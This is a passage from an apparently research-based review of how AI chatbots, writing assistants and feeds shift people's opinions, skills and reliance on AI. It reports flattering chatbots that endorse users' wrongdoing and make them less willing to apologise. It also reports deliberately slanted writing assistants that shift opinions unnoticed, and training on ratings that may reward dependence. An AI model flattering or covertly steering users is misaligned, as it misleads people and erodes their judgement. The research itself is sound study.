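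So both results can be true. The two-week effect, if real, is a lasting change in how people judge particular acts, and neither experiment demonstrates a lasting change in values. Brief contact may still be able to produce one. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites an older experiment, without AI, in which a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values had effects still detectable four weeks later.

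A momentary shift can also have lasting consequences if someone makes a decision during it. If Alice accepts the job during her conversation with the assistant, she may live abroad for years, and her life there may change her values in ways that the conversation did not. If she consults the assistant before every big decision, it may shift her priorities each time, even though a questionnaire given at another time would show nothing unusual. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated shifts add up, or whether people get used to the conversations and stop being influenced by them.

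### Suggestions and flattery

An AI system can affect people's opinions even without having a conversation with them. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of these people a writing assistant that suggested text as they typed and was set up to favour one side. People with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to say in a later survey that they held the assistant's opinion. The survey result is more interesting, since people who accept an assistant's suggestions will naturally produce text that agrees with it.

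Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people. Their abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports that people's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and appeared even among people who did not accept the suggested text, as Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports. Most participants didn't notice the bias or the change in their own attitudes, and warning them about possible bias made little difference.

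In both studies the researchers biased the assistant on purpose, and people gave their opinions after the writing task. The results show that slanted suggestions can shift opinions at least briefly, but not how slanted the suggestions in ordinary email programs are.

Flattering advice is closer to what people already get from chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was at fault in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

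Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds of messages. They randomly assigned people to a flattering or a non-flattering version, and checked that the flattering one endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. Afterwards, those who used the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who used the other version. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

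In a separate experiment, 804 people read an invented conflict and a chatbot's reply, and answered as if the conflict were their own. The differences were much larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. People probably hold firmer views about their own conflicts than about a stranger's, so experiments with invented stories may overstate how much chatbots affect people with real problems.

The live experiment compared two chatbots and had no group without one. The flattering chatbot may have made people more sure of themselves, or the other may have made them less sure, and probably both happened. The difference between using the flattering chatbot and using none might therefore be smaller than the difference the experiment found. It is also unclear whether people's values changed. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so its users may have cared about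 fairness as much as anyone but had less reason to think they had been unfair.

Even so, people rated the flattering chatbot's replies higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If developers train on such ratings, they will reward replies that make people less inclined to apologise. The experiment also shows that people can come to prefer one chatbot to another after a single conversation. This raises the question of how using AI changes people's desire for it.

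### Learning to want AI

To study this question, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). All the chatbots used the same model, but the researchers made some warmer and others colder by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the cold ones stayed emotionally distant. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics.

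At first, people found the warm chatbots more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired a little of the warm chatbots and grew to like the cold ones more. The warm chatbots seemed no more helpful than the cold ones at any stage.

People's desire for AI company did not simply follow their declining enjoyment. At the end of the month, people who had used warm chatbots said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100 compared with users of cold ones. They also reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the weeks. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", terms from the psychology of addiction. Using sadness at the end of conversations as their measure of wanting, they classified 23%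 of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

The effect is modest, and most people did not show the pattern. The largest group, about 45%, came to both like and want the chatbot more, as people might with any product they enjoy. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been regret that the study was ending. A month with a warm chatbot also brought no detectable improvement in people's emotional or social health, so it is harder to explain their growing interest in AI companionship as a response to benefits they had noticed.

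Repeated conversations seem to have mattered. In a parallel study, Kirk and colleagues had 1,506 other people talk to one of the chatbots once and questioned them a month later. Whether the chatbot was warm or cold made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, but the result suggests that a single conversation is unlikely to have a large effect on this preference that lasts a month.

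Moderately warm chatbots had the strongest effect on people's intentions, while the warmest put some people off, so more warmth did not always mean more attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than the version with the strongest effect, and found that models had been getting warmer each year. Their results are therefore relevant to general-purpose chatbots as well as to products sold as companions.

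In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied whether people would rather confide in a human or an AI. In two of their four studies, people recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to talk about it with a chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

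Most participants preferred AI from the start, and a few minutes with a chatbot barely changed that. About 68% of those assigned to a chatbot had chosen AI beforehand. Among those assigned to a person, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The before-and-after questions weren't worded identically, so the comparison is rough, but most of the difference between the groups afterwards seems to come from people who talked to a human stranger and then became more willing to do so again. They had found the stranger less judgmental than they expected.

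The longest of the four studies gives better evidence that AI use can increase the preference for AI. Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI to analyse 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) There was no group without AI, so these overall changes might have happened anyway, for example because of news about chatbots. However, the researchers had also assigned the topics at random:

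| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 | Change in share choosing a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | −10.3 points |
| Whatever the user liked | 24.9% | 34.4% | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.5 points |

The preference for AI grew only among people who were assigned personal topics or chose their own. General news about AI can't easily explain that, since it should have reached all three groups. The people who chose their own topics had the conversations closest to normal use. Fewer than 10% of those conversations were mainly about emotional support, yet the preference for AI rose almost as much in this group as it did among people assigned personal topics.

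The study has two important weaknesses. More than 2,500 people enrolled, but the final analysis excluded those who dropped out, missed too many sessions or used the chatbot too little. The results describe people willing to talk to ChatGPT almost every day for a month. Shi and colleagues also asked people whom they would choose to talk to, but did not track whom they actually turned to. Someone who says she would discuss a divorce with ChatGPT may still call her sister when it happens.

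A growing preference for AI can also come from learning. After five minutes with a chatbot, people in the shorter studies rated its emotional support about a point higher than they had expected. Someone who thought chatbots were useless for emotional support and finds they aren't has a good reason to change her choice. The results for the warm chatbots in the study by Kirk and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because people's interest in AI companionship grew while the chatbots' appeal was fading.

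### Feeds that people already use

Chatbot experiments usually ask people to have conversations they might not otherwise have had, whereas experiments on social media feeds can study products people already use, with the company's real algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on for some users and off for others over seven weeks, and found that political attitudes shifted only when they switched it on. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those moved to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among users who started on the algorithm, 22% of those moved off it and 23% of those who kept it held that view.

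The earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram tested the effect of switching the algorithm off. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. Switching off X's algorithm had no detectable effect on attitudes either, so the Facebook and Instagram results alone don't show that feed algorithms have no effect on political opinions.

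People may keep their new opinions partly because they still follow the conservative accounts they began to follow under X's algorithm, and so keep seeing the posts that encouraged those opinions. Gauthier and colleagues calculated what people newly exposed to the algorithm would have seen if they had gone back to a chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched to the algorithm.

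This fits with experimental research, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. Leaving the platform removes the posts from followed accounts as well as the algorithm, so it may reverse changes that switching to a chronological feed does not.

But the Facebook results could also mean that its algorithm had little effect on political attitudes in the first place. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different owners, users and content. On X, most of the shift seems to have been among Republicans and independents, who were probably more receptive to the conservative posts that the algorithm promoted. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might push some people left and others right, with little effect on the average. Nobody switched X's algorithm on and then off again for the same people, which would be the most direct test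 of whether the new attitudes last.

In the seven-week experiment on X, people's opinions on current issues changed, but their party identification and their hostility towards the other party did not. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift. They may also be more resistant to change, and the experiment was too short to show which explanation is right.

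### How large, how lasting and how noticeable?

These experiments used different scales and comparison groups, so their results can't be ranked exactly:

| Study | Comparison | Average difference | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Persuasive or unrelated chat | Moral ratings moved 0.5 points (leniency) or 1.2 points (severity) out of 9 | Right after; unclear at two weeks |
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | Neutral chat or fixed text | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations towards personal values | Right after; gone by the next task |
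| Cheng and colleagues | Flattering or non-flattering chat | 1.04 points out of 7 more "in the right" | Right after |
| Kirk and colleagues | A month with a warm or cold chatbot | 5.8 points out of 100 more interest in AI companionship | End of the month |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks with or without the algorithm | 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative attitudes | End of the seven weeks |

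The effects are mostly small to moderate, and they seem largest when the question is closest to what people have just been discussing. A chatbot can noticeably change how someone judges a particular quarrel or act. Seven weeks of a political feed changed general attitudes much less and did not change party identification. This is only a loose pattern across very different studies, but we would expect it if values are harder to change than opinions about single cases. Small average effects can still matter when hundreds of millions of people use the same few systems, especially if those systems push them in the same direction.

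Whether these changes last is the least settled question. Most of these researchers took their last measurements while people were still using the system or just after they stopped. The clearest follow-ups after a single session suggest that effects fade. The shift in value priorities was gone within minutes, and one warm conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The two-week result from Teng and colleagues suggests that effects can last, but the experiment needs to be repeated with randomly chosen directions. For long-term use, the most relevant experiment would have people use a chatbot for months, stop for months, and then answer questions about their values that are unrelated to their conversations. Until someone runs it, there isn't enough evidence to say whether chatbots permanently change people's values.

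The evidence that people fail to notice when a system influences them is somewhat better. The most direct comes from research on biased writing assistants, where most participants noticed neither the slant nor the change in themselves. Teng and colleagues also conclude that their participants were unaware, but they inferred this because participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk. They did not ask whether anyone had noticed an attempt to persuade them, and a person can notice such an attempt without disliking it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved, so their ratings alone would probably not have revealed the shift.

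## What happens to people's skills and habits when AI does the work?

Skills are easier to measure than values, because researchers can take the AI away and test what people can still do alone. Several studies have found that people did worse by themselves after using AI. But studies of doctors have had conflicting results, and so have trials of AI tutors.

### Help that replaces practice and help that adds to it

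People gain and keep skills through practice. Suppose Alice's assistant plans all her meals. She gets no practice, and after a year she may struggle to plan a healthy week by herself. If the assistant instead asked her to draft the plan and pointed out that she had forgotten breakfast, she would get more practice than she would without an assistant. Either way she ends up with a good plan, so the plan doesn't show whether she is getting better or worse at planning.

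Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for this difference among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Yao followed them from 2018 to 2025 and checked which ones reached two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns fit the idea that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise more and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. But the study was observational, and those who practised more may have been keener or more talented to begin with.

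How much practice people give up also depends on how easily they can get help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone.

Researchers use "deskilling" to mean the loss of a skill someone already has. AI can also leave people less capable than they would have been without it by keeping them from gaining a skill, as may happen when a learner lets AI do her exercises.

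### Giving up when the chatbot is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, some with a chatbot beside the problems and others with no help. The researchers had given the chatbot every solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. Then they removed the chatbot without warning and asked everyone to solve three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

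The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension. These are the results for the final three problems:

| Experiment | Solved, chatbot removed | Solved, never had chatbot | Skipped, chatbot removed | Skipped, never had chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions again (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
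| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the chatbot solved fewer problems in every experiment. They also skipped more, but in the second and largest experiment the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

The second experiment probably gives the better estimate for fractions. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and someone who was bad at fractions could avoid exclusion by copying the chatbot's answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without the chatbot but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the chatbot group probably kept more weak students. In the second, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before getting any help. The gap between the groups in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment.

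At the end of the second experiment, people who had the chatbot reported how they had used it:

| Use of the chatbot | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers (189 people) | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification (82) | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all (37) | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it (277) | 77% | 7% |

The people who asked the chatbot for answers did worst, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had it. But people chose how to use it. The 37 who had the chatbot but ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it, even though both groups practised unaided. The 37 were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, although the groups had similar scores on the three easy problems in the opening test. The same could be true of those who asked for hints.

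*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high school maths students unrestricted access to GPT-4. These students solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it, while a version limited to tutor-style guidance avoided the harm. Liu and colleagues, citing the same experiment, write that the guidance only partly reduced the harm. In both accounts, the harm depended on the kind of help students received.

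The experiments on persistence lasted about 15 minutes, and the researchers tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect may have worn off within hours. Some people may also have skipped questions because they were annoyed at losing the chatbot without warning. In the later experiments, the researchers also took a panel of test-taking tips away from the comparison group, but losing tips is much less irritating than losing a tool that supplies every answer.

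### Learning to program with AI

People at work often have to learn something new while finishing a task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards, all of them took a quiz on Trio without AI.

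Programmers who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the trial. Those with the assistant didn't finish significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding mistakes in code. Programmers without AI had practised this more, since they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI.

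Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four people let it write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, nearly as high as the programmers without AI. Another four, who kept asking the assistant to check or repair their code, were slowest and scored lowest, at 24%. Two people had the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result, and they scored 86%. So it seems possible to use AI heavily and still learn, although groups this small can differ by luck and people chose their own approach.

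The trial was limited to one library and about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. The programmers didn't need Trio for their jobs, and the researchers had told them to work as fast as possible for a flat fee, so they had little reason to learn it. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so the trial shows how AI affected learning one new tool, but it can't show whether AI weakens skills they already had. The assistant was a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use coding agents, which need less human involvement.

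### Do experienced doctors lose skill?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) covers 19 already skilled doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

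In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, which was on some days and off on others. In the three months before it was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

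But other things changed between the two periods this study compared. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the extra workload could explain the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, though the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. And the two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as we would expect from regression to the mean.

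The examinations with the AI on give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the original 28.4%. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, we would expect the AI to make up for it. This suggests that something else, such as workload, may have reduced detection whether or not the AI was on. However, the shortfall with AI could be chance, and Budzyń and colleagues interpret the figures differently, suggesting that AI looks helpful in many randomised trials partly because doctors in those trials have become worse without it.

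For *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found only this Polish study. A larger Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

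| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore fade once doctors go back to working without AI. The AI also made no detectable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it much.

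The Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. They gained about 17 months of ordinary experience between the first and last phases, which may have hidden some harm from the AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. AI may even help new doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better work on their own than conventionally trained doctors, but the study included only six people.

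### Why trials of AI tutors disagree

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 found mixed results for AI tutors, which developers build to increase skill rather than to finish the task. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Oreopoulos and Low found much smaller gains in Tennessee. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026) compared sections of the same course, across 30 instructors at a US university, and reports that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

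The Tennessee trial ran for two years in 18 middle schools. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose grades in which students who were behind in maths would use Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, during their daily remedial sessions. The site included Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which often included other maths software without an AI tutor. Over a school year, the programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations.

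The AI tutor may have contributed little to these gains, which were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without it. Students seldom used the tutor, and the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. Students contacted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is therefore better evidence of what happens when schools offer students a tutor that won't give answers than of what such a tutor could teach a student who talked to it regularly.

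Differences in use could explain part of the gap with Sierra Leone, where teachers led the sessions. The teaching students would get without the tutor probably matters too. Oreopoulos and Low note that maths software tends to help most when it replaces especially weak teaching, and the Tennessee students who didn't get the tutor were already learning in small groups. An AI tutor on WhatsApp also produced a large gain, 0.36 standard deviations, in 11 schools in Ghana.

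The university result is harder to interpret because final grades depend on coursework and marking as well as on what students can do alone, so they aren't directly comparable with the maths tests in the other two trials. A lower grade also doesn't show how a student used the tutor. If students used it to avoid working through the material, the loss would resemble the one Bastani and colleagues found with unrestricted GPT-4.

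### Two weeks without AI

AI can replace habits as well as skills. Before she had an assistant, Alice might have phoned her sister for a recipe and ended up talking about other things. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people see more of each other when they stop using AI. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI sites. About 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so few were deliberately replacing friends with a chatbot.

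Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among those who gave up AI for the whole period than among those who gave it up for a day. The two-week group also met more people in person. Their time spent socialising didn't rise significantly on average, but the gap between the groups widened over time. Both groups worked for about as long.

Some participants explained the change in their own words. About 8% of the responses mentioned asking other people for help instead of AI, and about 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, but 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. The effects on loneliness were larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but daily time spent on it made no difference.

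The effects are small, and Zhao and colleagues found no improvement in mood or general well-being. Participants knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to feel more sociable. They were also volunteers willing to give it up for $40 a week, and people who depend on AI for their jobs might have refused. About 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for this, but no adjustment can fully account for missing responses.

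The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after people could use AI again. By then, those who had given it up for longer also felt more competent and more in control of their choices, although they hadn't at the end of the two-week break from AI. Zhao and colleagues measured how competent people felt but did not test what they could do.

### How losing a skill can increase demand for AI

If people can do less alone, they have more reason to want help. Suppose Alice needs 60 minutes to write a weekly report by herself and 20 minutes with her assistant, so the assistant saves her 40 minutes. After a year without practice, she would need 90 minutes alone. The assistant now saves her 70 minutes, although it hasn't improved. She would probably pay more for it and be more upset to lose it.

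The developers of Alice's assistant could easily mistake this for a better product. Compared with the no-AI baseline, in which Alice would still write the report in 60 minutes, the assistant still saves her 40 minutes, but she is worse off whenever it is unavailable. If the developers train the assistant on how much people use it or how highly they rate it, they may reward it for making people less able to manage without it. As in Bob's case, the person scoring the AI is someone it has changed.

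There is still little evidence for the whole loop. Liu and colleagues suggest one way it could work, though they did not test it. When AI finishes a task in seconds, people start to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels harder and asking for help becomes more tempting. METR struggled to find developers willing to work without AI, and in an early pilot of the Trio experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Both findings show strong demand for AI, but people might refuse to give it up simply because it is useful, even if their skills are as good as ever.

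The loop may also run in reverse, with time away from AI leading people to use it less. In the deactivation experiment, people who had gone without AI for longer reported using it less than the other group did two weeks after they could use it again. However, among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups didn't differ significantly in messages sent or time spent. The break may have changed people's impression of how much they used AI more than it changed their actual use.

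High demand is therefore weak evidence that an AI system benefits people, though it isn't evidence of harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a related gap in the evidence. Usage data cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them applying skills they already have. Controlled studies can measure whether people gain new skills, but only on a small scale. The paper concludes that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

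Testing people without AI would help, but someone still has to decide which skills are worth keeping. Most people who use calculators would do worse at long division than their grandparents, and few of them mind. Liu and colleagues argue that fractions are different for children, because a child who never masters them can't go on to algebra. Shen and Tamkin make a similar case for debugging, since programmers who can't find errors can't check the code that AI writes. Alice could reasonably let her report-writing skills decline if nothing else depends on them, but she may find that hard to judge once she no longer uses them.

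## What happens when people and AI models learn from each other at scale?

Developers usually train one model on feedback from many people and then offer it to all of them. An opinion that Alice expresses to her assistant can therefore influence what the model tells strangers, and their opinions can influence what it tells her. Experiments on individuals can't show where this exchange leads, because it takes place across a whole population over years, so researchers have relied mostly on mathematical models and simulations, along with some data on what people write.

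### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this exchange could trap a population in a false belief. They call it lock-in when a belief becomes dominant and very hard to change.

Suppose a chatbot's users want to know how long a brand of battery lasts. Each user tests a battery now and then and gets a slightly different result. They tell the chatbot what they believe, and it combines their beliefs into one estimate that it reports to everyone. Each user treats that estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes her own belief. She becomes more confident than her tests justify and brings this extra confidence back to the chatbot, which passes it on to everyone else.

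The model has N participants, made up of one AI and N − 1 people who don't talk to each other. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as strong. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the probability that people ever settle on the true answer is zero. If the product is 1 or less, they are certain to reach the truth eventually.

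The product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ shows how much confidence grows in one trip around the loop. The AI's belief reaches N − 1 people, who each give it a weight of λ₂. They all send it back to the AI, which gives it a weight of λ₁. With 100 users and weights of 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. This is exactly the boundary, where people still reach the truth but become overconfident on the way.

If both weights rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21. The earliest tests then eventually count about 45 times as much as equally good tests made 20 trips later, so a few unlucky results at the start can settle the answer permanently, even though people keep testing. If both weights fall to 0.09, the product is 0.81. Repetition then makes any piece of evidence count at most about five times as much as it should, and new tests eventually correct early mistakes.

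Qiu and colleagues describe the condition for lock-in as relatively weak, since a large N makes it easy to meet. But they note that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. If the AI averaged its users' beliefs instead of adding up their confidence, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's belief more than their own, however many users it had. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users, either of which could break the loop.

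The theorem applies only to questions with a true answer, such as how many hours a battery lasts. There may be no correct answer to how much Alice should value ambition compared with family. Qiu and colleagues suggest that populations could also converge on harmful values, but their proof doesn't cover this. The overconfidence might still extend to values, because Alice could become surer of hers by hearing them repeated by a source that seems independent.

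### Simulated opinions and real messages

Qiu and colleagues simulated how opinions might lock in by having 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play people with views on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that read all their views and broadcast a summary. Opinions were measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and on every topic the group converged near one end. In one run, opinions were split at first, with an average near 0.5, but after 200 rounds they had gathered around 0.9.

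The researchers had told the simulated people that the authority was an expert and how much to trust it, but had given them no new evidence. GPT-4.1-Nano also played everyone, so the convergence may partly reflect how readily that model agrees with others. Real people may be less uniform. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which participants in a network revised stories. Networks of only AI models lost diversity, while those that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

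Qiu and colleagues tested whether real users' messages became less diverse when a chat website switched to a newer version of a model. They used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website. They extracted the concepts from people's messages, focused on those about morality, politics or religion, and measured how closely related these concepts were.

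At all three switches to a new model version in the data, the trend in diversity turned downwards. Over the whole period, though, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users to check that the effect did not come from different people arriving. Among these users, diversity fell after new versions on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main measure (p = 0.07).

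The data can't show that a feedback loop caused these changes. For example, people might ask about different things because a new version is better at some tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity dropped, and they don't know whether OpenAI trained its models on these conversations. Messages about fewer subjects also don't imply that people's values have become more alike, since people who all ask about abortion can still disagree about it.

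### An assistant with an outdated picture of its user

Values could also get stuck if everyone had a separate assistant. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind study this possibility in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Their model follows three quantities:

- V, the person's values.
- M, the assistant's running estimate of those values.
- E, the values that would serve the person best in the current environment.

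Leaving out random exploration and the influence of friends, the update rules are:

M(t + 1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t))

At each step, the assistant's estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's values. This λ is unrelated to the weights in the battery example. The person moves a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate, because she keeps hearing advice based on it, and a fraction w of the way towards E, because she learns from experience. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but it measures the assistant's influence on her.

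Now suppose the environment changes at a steady speed v. Eventually V and M also move at speed v, each a constant distance behind. For M to keep up, λ(V − M) must equal v, so the assistant's estimate trails the person by v/λ. It therefore pulls her back by αv/λ at every step. To move forward by v despite this pull, she must learn v + αv/λ from the environment at each step. Since she learns w times her distance from E, that distance is

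E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w.

This agrees with the paper's result, which has the same expression in the form v(α + λ)/(λw). With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the lag depends on the assistant as follows:

| Assistant | α | λ | Lag behind the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.10 |
| Slow to update | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Slow to update, twice the influence | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Quick to update | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

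A slow assistant makes the person's lag five times as long. An assistant that updates quickly adds much less lag, but any influence makes the lag longer than it would be without AI. This follows from the assumption that the assistant knows only about the person's past. A real assistant might also tell Alice that her industry is shrinking or that her doctor's advice has changed, which would increase w. With the slow assistant, w would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.5 to cancel the added lag.

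### Trust traps

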